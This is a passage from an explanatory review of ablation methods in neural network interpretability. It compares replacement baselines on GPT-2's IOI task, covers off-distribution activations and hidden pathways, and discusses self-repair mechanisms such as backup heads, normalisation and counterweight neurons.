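| Zero | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
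| Resample | 2 or 6 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 4 | 4 or 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing A with zero switches on the term 3 ReLU(1 − A), which natural values never trigger, and the network outputs 3, which it never does on a real input. Replacing A with its mean avoids that term but leaves the second one switched off, so the network behaves as if A were always 2. Resampling gives the wrong natural value half the time. The best constant makes the network output 1, midway between the two right answers, which is what we would want from a network with no information about which input it received. By Li and Janson's reasoning, deletion accounts for at most 1 unit of damage. The other 4 units under zero ablation, and the other 1 under the mean or resampling, are spoofing.

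Resampling also leaves a choice about when to average. The table averages the damage from each draw, as Li and Janson do. *The Hydra Effect* instead recommends averaging the ablated outputs over many draws. Here that average is 1 for either input, and the damage relative to the original output is only 1.

The damage from counterfactual ablation depends on how the prompts are paired. It is 4 if the matched prompt always has the other value of A, and 0 if it always has the same value. Optimal ablation can't get the damage as low as 0, which is possible here because the inserted value still identifies the input.

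### How the baselines compare on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on the IOI task, and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the ablated and original predictions. They also ranked the components by damage under each ablation method and scored each ranking's similarity to the one from counterfactual ablation, with 1 meaning identical.

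| Ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this one's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

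For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as replacing the component's output with the best constant, and mean ablation does about three times as much. If Li and Janson's reasoning is right, spoofing causes most of the damage that the older total ablations measure on this task.

When choosing which components belong in a pathway, their ranking matters more than the size of the damage, and zero ablation gives the clear outlier among the rankings. Its correlation with the counterfactual ranking is 0.590, so many components could rank differently under the two methods. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion, since matched prompts keep the inserted values consistent with the rest of the sentence. But it isn't a ground truth, because it traces only what depends on the names, and the last column suggests that it can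 mislead as well. For the median component, it does hardly more damage than the best constant, but its average damage is about eight times as high, so it must do far more damage in at least some components.

The differences also appear in whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits of about 1,000 connections under each baseline. The circuits found with optimal ablation had 32% less damage than those found with counterfactual ablation, 62% less than with the mean and 88% less than with resampling, even though optimal ablation used only one fitted constant per component for all token positions after the first, while the other baselines could use a different value at each position.

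### Objections to optimal ablation

A fitted constant may make a circuit look more faithful than it is. If we ablate every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the constants contain more than 18,000 adjustable numbers, which might supply something the circuit needs but lacks. Li and Janson answer that constants can't compute anything, because they are the same for every input. This means they can't identify the right name, but they could still push the model towards outputting some name.

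To test whether fitted constants can make a wrong circuit look good, Li and Janson compared circuits found by search with random circuits of similar size. On IOI, the random circuits had an average damage of 2.72 with fitted constants and 4.53 with means, while the circuits found by search had 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Fitting therefore helps random circuits, but they still do far worse than the circuits found by search. Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 rounds instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller check suggested that random circuits gain little from more. A harder test than random circuits would be a circuit that contains half of the real mechanism, with constants that make up for part of the rest.

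Li and Janson found that, under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit did only 29% less damage than the hand-built one. Under the other baselines, smaller circuits did 84 to 85% less damage than it did. They infer that the hand-built circuit was nearly optimal and that spoofing had hidden this. But we would see the same pattern if optimal ablation's constants were compensating for parts that the hand-built circuit lacks.

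The risk is plainer in their work on factual recall, where GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They overwrote the subject's tokens, restored the original activations of a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% when they overwrote the subject with a fitted constant. With random noise, the older method, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. However, they fitted the constant separately for each group of layers to make the restored model's predictions as good as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The constant's lower scores elsewhere are more convincing, averaging 1.7% for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, compared with 7.0% for noise.

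Fitting the replacement constants doesn't always make a circuit match the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that fitting them jointly for each circuit brought some circuits for a code-completion task closer to the full model but left large gaps for IOI.

Minimizing the damage also doesn't guarantee a natural internal state. In the worked example, A = 5 and A = 2/3 both give the minimum damage of 1. But A = 2/3 produces its output, y = 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, through the term that natural values never trigger. A fitting procedure that uses only the output would rate the two constants equally.

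More fundamentally, the right replacement depends on what we want to know, which isn't always how little damage the removal can do. *Causal scrubbing* describes a model, trained with dropout, that normally relies on two modules, M1 and M2. If M2 outputs zero, a third module takes over and the model performs almost as well. The best constant can't do more damage than zero, so both methods would make M2 look unimportant. Resampling would do considerable damage, because the model goes on using M2's output even when that output comes from the wrong input. Optimal ablation therefore correctly measures how well the model could manage without M2, but resampling is the better test of whether the intact model uses M2, which is what a claim of faithfulness requires. An engineer who plans to delete M2 from the finished model without replacing it should use zero.

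### When zero and the mean disagree

The choice of replacement value can determine whether there is any effect to explain. For example, some circuits that *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected with counterfactual ablation scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B produced a similar reversal for a single attention head. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, which is the typical sign of an induction mechanism. The aim was to find which head in layer 12 drives this feature.

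| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation none of these four heads reduces it, and no head in the layer changes it by more than about 14%.

Replacing head 3's output with the mean may understate the head's importance. The average came from the same artificial sequences as the test, all of which contained a repetition, so it may preserve part of what head 3 contributes when a word repeats, just as an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name recurs. An average over sequences without repetitions would have been more informative, and so would resampling, which the experiment didn't include. The percentages also come from one run on one layer of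 one model, so we can't infer from them how often such reversals occur, but they are a good reason to check any result from zero ablation against a second baseline.

Different baselines sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples teach a model to add 1 to every sum, so that the right answer to 3 + 3 is 7. Ablating a set of heads made the model give the ordinary sum, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the head's output on a matched prompt. The mean came from 100 examples of standard addition, so it did not include the extra 1 that the experiment was meant to remove.

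## When does an ablation put the model in a state it never reaches?

Whichever baseline we choose, an ablated network runs from an internal state the experimenter constructed. That state is off-distribution if no ordinary input produces it. Training adjusts the weights based on outputs for training inputs, so it only takes into account the internal states those inputs produce. Two networks could agree on every training input and still respond very differently to a state that no training input produces. The response to such a state may therefore reveal little about how the network normally works.

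### The mean can be as unnatural as zero

Mean ablation can put the model in a state it never reaches, because the mean can be fairly close to all the natural activations without being one of them. Researchers often assume that zero ablation has this problem and mean ablation avoids it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, calls mean ablation "distribution-aware" and uses it to avoid the shifts that zeroing causes. Miller and colleagues make the milder claim that mean and resample ablation keep a model closer to its usual activations. For the mean, this is true in one sense, since it has the smallest average squared distance from the natural activations of any constant.

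Zero is sometimes a more typical activation than the mean. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing parts of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. If these networks used ReLUs, as most did at the time, a likely reason is that their neurons often output zero but may rarely output values near their mean, which averages many zeros with a few large activations.

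### Two neurons on a circle

Suppose that two neurons always have the activations

a₁ = cos θ, a₂ = sin θ

where the angle θ depends on the input and all angles are equally common. Every natural state lies on a circle of radius 1. The mean is the centre, (0, 0), so zero and mean ablation are the same operation here, and both produce a state that no input does.

Now suppose that a later unit computes

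d = ReLU(0.5 − r), where r = √(a₁² + a₂²)

One neuron can't compute r from a₁ and a₂, but a few layers can approximate it. On natural inputs r is always 1, so d is always 0 during training and the weight that connects it to the output never receives a gradient. Unless training uses weight decay, this weight stays at its initial value. If that value is 10, setting both neurons to their means adds 5 to the output through d alone. An experimenter who doesn't know about d will attribute that change to the loss of what the two neurons normally contribute.

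Ablating just one neuron usually moves the state off the circle too. For example, one input might have the state (0.96, 0.28) and another (0.28, 0.96).

| Change to the first input's state | New state | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 | 0 |
| Both neurons set to zero or their means | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| First neuron set to its mean | (0, 0.28) | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| First neuron set to its value on the other input | (0.28, 0.28) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
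| Both neurons set to their values on the other input | (0.28, 0.96) | 1 | 0 |

Setting the first neuron to its mean activates d on a third of all inputs. Resampling it activates d about one time in twelve and can also push the state outside the circle, up to a distance of √2 from the centre. *The Hydra Effect* calls resampling probably the most principled choice because every inserted set of activations occurs naturally. The inserted activations do occur naturally, but combining them with the rest of the network's activations may still produce an unnatural state. In the last row, for example, the two neurons are back on the circle, but other neurons still hold information about the original input.

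Llama 3.1 8B contains a real counterpart of this circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lie around a loop, in the order of the week. They then overwrote the activation with points between two days, following either the loop or a straight line through its interior. Probability passed from each day to the next along the loop, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the line. They also tested months, letters and ages, and in some of the tests, unrelated words became more probable near the line's midpoint than any one of the possible answers. The average over all seven days should also lie inside the loop, so ordinary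 mean ablation would put the model in a similar region.

### Why mixing natural states can produce an unnatural one

The circle is hollow, which makes it easy to leave. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, analysed a more forgiving case, a filled disc of radius R around a centre c. Take two natural states, c + u and c + v, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is c + (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc whenever

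u₁² + v₂² > R²

With u = (R, 0) and v = (0, R), for example, it is at a distance of R√2 from the centre.

Grant and colleagues also prove a general version. If no such swap can leave a set of states, the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state and patching in one coordinate at a time, each from a natural state that has the required value. Since no swap leaves the set, the combination must be in it. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

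The same argument applies to whole attention heads if we concatenate their outputs into one vector. Swapping some heads and not others can then put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, unless every combination of the heads' individual outputs occurs on some input, which is implausible for heads that process the same text.

The theorem guarantees that some swaps leave the natural set, but not that most do, or that they go far. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three common methods on models from the Llama family:

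- Mean-difference patching takes the average activations of two groups of inputs and adds the difference between them to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximate reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector so that a few directions hold one piece of information, and then swaps only those directions between two inputs.

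For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, as measured by earth mover's distance (how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to turn it into the other). Each method alters only one part of the network, whereas a keep-only test overwrites most of it, so there is little reason to expect keep-only tests to produce activations closer to natural ones.

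### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state doesn't always affect the output. If W is the next weight matrix and we add a vector v with Wv = 0 to the activation h, then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything computed from that product stays the same. If a later layer uses only the sign of some quantity, we can give that quantity an unnatural size without changing the result. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless.

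They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or when it causes a dormant change, which affects behaviour only in some contexts. Their example of a hidden pathway has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "class A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Class A inputs produce the state (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting B's average from A's gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to B's states to turn them into class A states.

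| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A's two states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching changes the answer to A in both cases, as intended, but in the first case it does so entirely through u₃, which is zero on every natural input.

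Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the patched state to the nearest mixture of A's natural states, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But that mixture is the average in the last row, which is just as unnatural, and the network doesn't classify it as A. The zeros in the u₃ column are better evidence that the divergence is the cause.

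To show a dormant change, they add a context signal that favours a third class, C. The patched state gives A when the signal is 0.5 but C when it is 0.9, although a signal of 0.9 never produces C on natural inputs. Testing only at 0.5 would not reveal the problem.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If we claim only that adding a certain vector makes the network answer A, the route through u₃ confirms it, but the same result is misleading if we claim that the network normally uses this vector's direction to distinguish A from B. Even a change v with Wv = 0 can mislead us about a single weight, because it changes the individual products of weights and activations without changing their sums. Faithfulness is a claim about how the network normally works, so a hidden pathway always counts against a test of faithfulness.

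### A remedy for trained interventions

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to DAS. When DAS swaps one piece of information, the result should have a known combination of properties, and natural inputs often have that combination. The remedy averages the activations on those inputs and adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for the distance between the swapped state and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and found directions that worked better on classes held out of training.

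The penalty reduces harmful and harmless divergence alike, and even a small remaining divergence can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty's target is an average, so it could be a state the model never reaches, like the centre of the circle. The penalty also requires an intervention with adjustable parameters, so it can't help someone who only wants to remove 100 attention heads. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

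### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, went looking for such a method. In an ordinary model nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so they planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value that u · x reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change.

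The prompts test subject-verb agreement or the choice between "he" and "she". Each intervention alters the residual stream at one token and succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits a second prompt. Liu and Chen established the ground truth by switching off the planted units and running the intervention again. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

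Some planted units wrote directly to the output, and others drove existing neurons outside their natural ranges. In the hardest version, called in-range, the planted units drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of activations was unnatural.

An obvious way to detect such cases is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead. It finds the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, clamps the neuron to that range, and measures how much of the logit difference LD is lost:

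HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median natural |LD|

A variant moves each layer's activations towards the closest natural ones before clamping them. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest scores across models and tasks for identifying which successes used the wrong mechanism. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
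|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in single neurons | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was misleading on the pronoun task. It scored below 0.5 in every model because the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

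The high scores in the first row are inflated, because clamping a normally inactive unit is almost the same as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They consider the in-range results the informative ones and think the problem is still open.

Liu and Chen also found that DAS tends to find hidden pathways, since it searches for any direction that changes the answer. When they trained DAS on the pronoun task with visible pathways present, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of its successes. On verb agreement, the share ranged from below 1% to 76%. Similarly, the pruning searches in ReLU networks aimed only to preserve the output and ended up with neurons that had been dead in the original network. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under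 5%. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made it succeed less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the visible pathways.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Under clamping, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical logit difference, except with DAS in Qwen2.5 7B, again barred from some of the main directions, where the figure reached about 30% on verb agreement. But the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted in-range cases, so it can't rule out hidden pathways of that kind. Each of these interventions also changed only one vector at one token, which disturbs the model much less than a keep-only test does.

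### Later layers can correct an unnatural state

A model may also recover from an unnatural state. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took activations from natural text in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B and shuffled each coordinate independently across these activations. This resamples each coordinate separately and preserves its mean and variance. Natural vectors usually grew slightly longer from layer to layer, but the shuffled ones shrank at many layers.

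Finlayson and colleagues also generated random vectors whose coordinates had the same means, variances and correlations as those of natural vectors. At the best layer, growth alone distinguished the two with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. Matching these statistics is therefore not enough to make a state natural.

As the artificial vectors passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, which would limit the damage from an unnatural state. But they also found that natural activations occupy many separate regions, so later layers might pull an ablated state into the region that belongs to a different input. Error correction therefore doesn't necessarily make the result of an ablation easier to interpret.

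### Ways to stay close to natural states

The simplest precaution is counterfactual ablation with prompts that differ as little as possible. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why this helps. We can estimate a head's effect by inserting its output on prompt B into a run on prompt A, or its output on A into a run on B. The two estimates would agree if the effects of the head and of the rest of the model simply added up. For a smooth network, the difference between them is at most

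‖δ_head‖ × ‖δ_rest‖ × C

where the first two factors are how far the change of prompt moves the head's output and everything that bypasses the head, and C is the maximum curvature of the later computation. Closer prompts make both distances smaller.

In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two ways of ranking heads was 0.996 for verb-agreement prompts that differed in one word, 0.919 for IOI prompts with the names swapped, and only 0.509 when the second IOI prompt used three unrelated names. However, closely matched prompts test a narrower piece of information.

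If we know the shape of the natural states, we can move activations along it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with the days of the week, but we have to find and fit that shape for each concept. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a more general approach, which trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations and uses it to move altered activations back towards natural ones. This might restore some of the information that the ablation was meant to remove. It also makes only the altered activation look natural, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that we need to check the later layers too. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and repeating it in different contexts, which any ablation study could do.

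### Retraining after removal

An older approach is to train a network on the altered data, so that the data is no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. The test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and retrains the network. A good ranking should lower the retrained network's accuracy more than a random one does. Khakzar and colleagues used ROAR to judge their pathway maps.

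When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a classifier trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information.

But the 63.53% accuracy comes from a different network than the one we wanted to explain. That network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored, so its accuracy measures how much information is left in the images, not what the original network did with them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

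Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), give reason to doubt that a better ROAR score means a better explanation. They blurred the maps of important pixels before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because the test then removes pixels in solid patches, which hides an object better than removing scattered pixels does. On a set of bird photographs, the retrained network was 28% accurate when half of each image was removed as one random rectangle, and 71% accurate when the same number of pixels were removed at scattered random positions.

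A difference in blurriness could explain why Khakzar and colleagues' method narrowly beats GradCAM. Retraining a model after removing heads or neurons, as Voita and colleagues did with their translation model, produces a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

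## Why do other components seem to compensate for a removed one?

Transformers often seem to adapt to the loss of a component even without retraining. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components change their outputs, often in ways that partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make a component that the model relies on look unimportant in a removal test.

### Direct and total effects

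Since the final residual stream is a sum, each component adds its own share to the logit of the right token:

DE = (w · c) / S

Here c is the component's output, w is the vector that the unembedding matrix assigns to the right token, and S is the number by which the last normalisation step divides, held at its value in the intact model. This share is the component's direct effect. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when we overwrite c and let everything downstream recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

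self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it usually brings this close to zero, so ΔDE = −0.5, and the logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A removal test measures only the 0.2 drop. If self-repair were 0.5, the test would measure no change, and a pruning algorithm would discard a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit in the intact model.

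The comparison works only for components that directly raise the answer's logit. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit act by changing where the Name Movers attend, so they can be important even if their direct effect is small.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit were the first known case of this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which trains a network to work without some of its activations. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout.

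Researchers gave a model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect, which includes changes in later layers, to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in later compensation.

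McGrath and colleagues saw two kinds of change after removing an attention layer. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. In other cases, late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the model's top choice, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted that choice was gone. A removal test can't distinguish these two changes, as a simplified example shows.

| | Removed component | Later component | Logit |
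|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition, intact | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Opposition, ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the logit falls by 1, the direct effect falls by 3, and self-repair is 2. But in the first case, the later component subtracts two thirds of whatever the earlier one adds, with or without an ablation. In the second, the later component does nothing until the earlier one is removed.

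The IOI circuit seems to contain both kinds. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, so it isn't a response to damage. Ablating the Name Movers removes their prediction of a name, so the head has less to suppress. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had no large negative effect in the intact model and started to favour the right name only after the ablation.

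### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They resampled one head at a time in models from several families, using a million tokens of text for the smaller models. For many heads in later layers, subsequent changes in the model partly compensated for the loss, but the amount of compensation varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes these changes more than compensated, and the model did better without the head.

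One of the two mechanisms they identified involves no other head or neuron. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, S falls to S′ and the last normalisation step amplifies everything that is left. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The scale matters less when we measure the difference between two logits. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so the first term would be only 0.07.

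Removing a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to shrink the residual stream, because the head's output usually points the same way as that of other components predicting the token. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale changed in the direction that compensates for the removal on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages aren't typical of heads in general. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This estimate is rough, because the ratios for some tokens were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda had to cap every ratio between 0 and 100%.

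The other mechanism is anti-erasure, which is the opposition shown in the table, but at the level of single neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama 7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and on over 40% of the selected tokens a single neuron offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out.

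Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to be likely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond to the ablated one in the intact model, and that the ablation only reveals this response. An ordinary ablation can't show that the response was already there because it tests a single replacement value, so they varied the value in steps.

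Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer. They measured the margin between the logits for the right verdict and the wrong one. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of this margin. They call these neurons the core.

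If a core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, let m = (a + a′)/2 be the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a the difference. Any replacement value v then corresponds to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, so that it signals the opposite class. A dose of 0 puts it midway between the two, where it favours neither answer.

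At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the margin. They worked with "directions", each of which has a fixed output vector and a varying strength. Most were single MLP neurons, and the others were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. To measure a direction's contribution E, they swapped its strength for its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. They propose that

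E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution at the neutral dose and the slope γ is its coupling to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes on part of the core's signal and loses it when the core does.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B is a clear example of a counterweight. It lowered the margin by about 0.76 in the intact model and by about 0.39 on the fitted line at the neutral dose. At a dose of −1 it had almost no effect. The 0.37 rise in its contribution when the core is ablated means only that it lowers the margin less, though someone who saw the rise might mistake it for compensation.

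The core could influence 81 directions, and 68 of them had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the rest of the network, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

The lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but it is weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at the new doses better, and so did a curve with a quadratic term, although the curvature was small. Beyond −1, where the core takes values outside the pair's natural range, most responses flattened and the line no longer fitted.

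### One ablation, many doses

Zero and mean ablation use the same replacement value for every prompt, but the dose also depends on m and Δ, which vary. Suppose a core neuron has the activations below, whose mean is 3.5, on two pairs of statements. Suppose also that a counterweight has own = −0.4 and γ = −0.4, so it contributes −0.8 in the intact model.

| Statement | Activation | Partner's activation | Dose, zero ablation | Dose, mean ablation | Rise in counterweight, mean ablation |
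|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, true | 6 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| First pair, false | 2 | 6 | +2 | +0.25 | 0.3 |
| Second pair, true | 3.5 | 2.5 | −6 | +1 | 0 |
| Second pair, false | 2.5 | 3.5 | +6 | −1 | 0.8 |

For the first statement, m = 4 and Δ = −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2 and mean ablation gives 2(4 − 3.5)/(−4) = −0.25. Zero ablation reverses the core's signal on the true statements and strengthens it on the false ones, because a low activation indicates "false" for this neuron. It doesn't remove the signal from any of them. Mean ablation gives the neutral dose on average, but it leaves the signal on the third statement unchanged and reverses it on the fourth.

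The last column shows how a fixed slope can look like noisy self-repair. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, yet the apparent compensation ranges from 0 to 0.8. Resampling adds more variation, because the dose is near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement of the same class and near −1 when it comes from the opposite class. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it on ordinary text. They studied one true-or-false task and took measurements only at the token where the model gives its answer.

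They also ran one check on a different task. In GPT-2 small, they applied doses to two of the Name Movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, using pairs of IOI sentences with the names swapped. Seven of the ten IOI heads in later layers responded linearly to the dose, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Five of the others had previously been labelled backups, and the last was 10.0, the third Name Mover.

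Two of the three exceptions hardly responded. The third, the other Negative Name Mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters set head 10.7 along with the two Name Movers. The check also confirmed that ordinary ablations give uneven doses. Mean ablation of head 9.6 put 40% of the sentence pairs outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

### Does the network react to damage?

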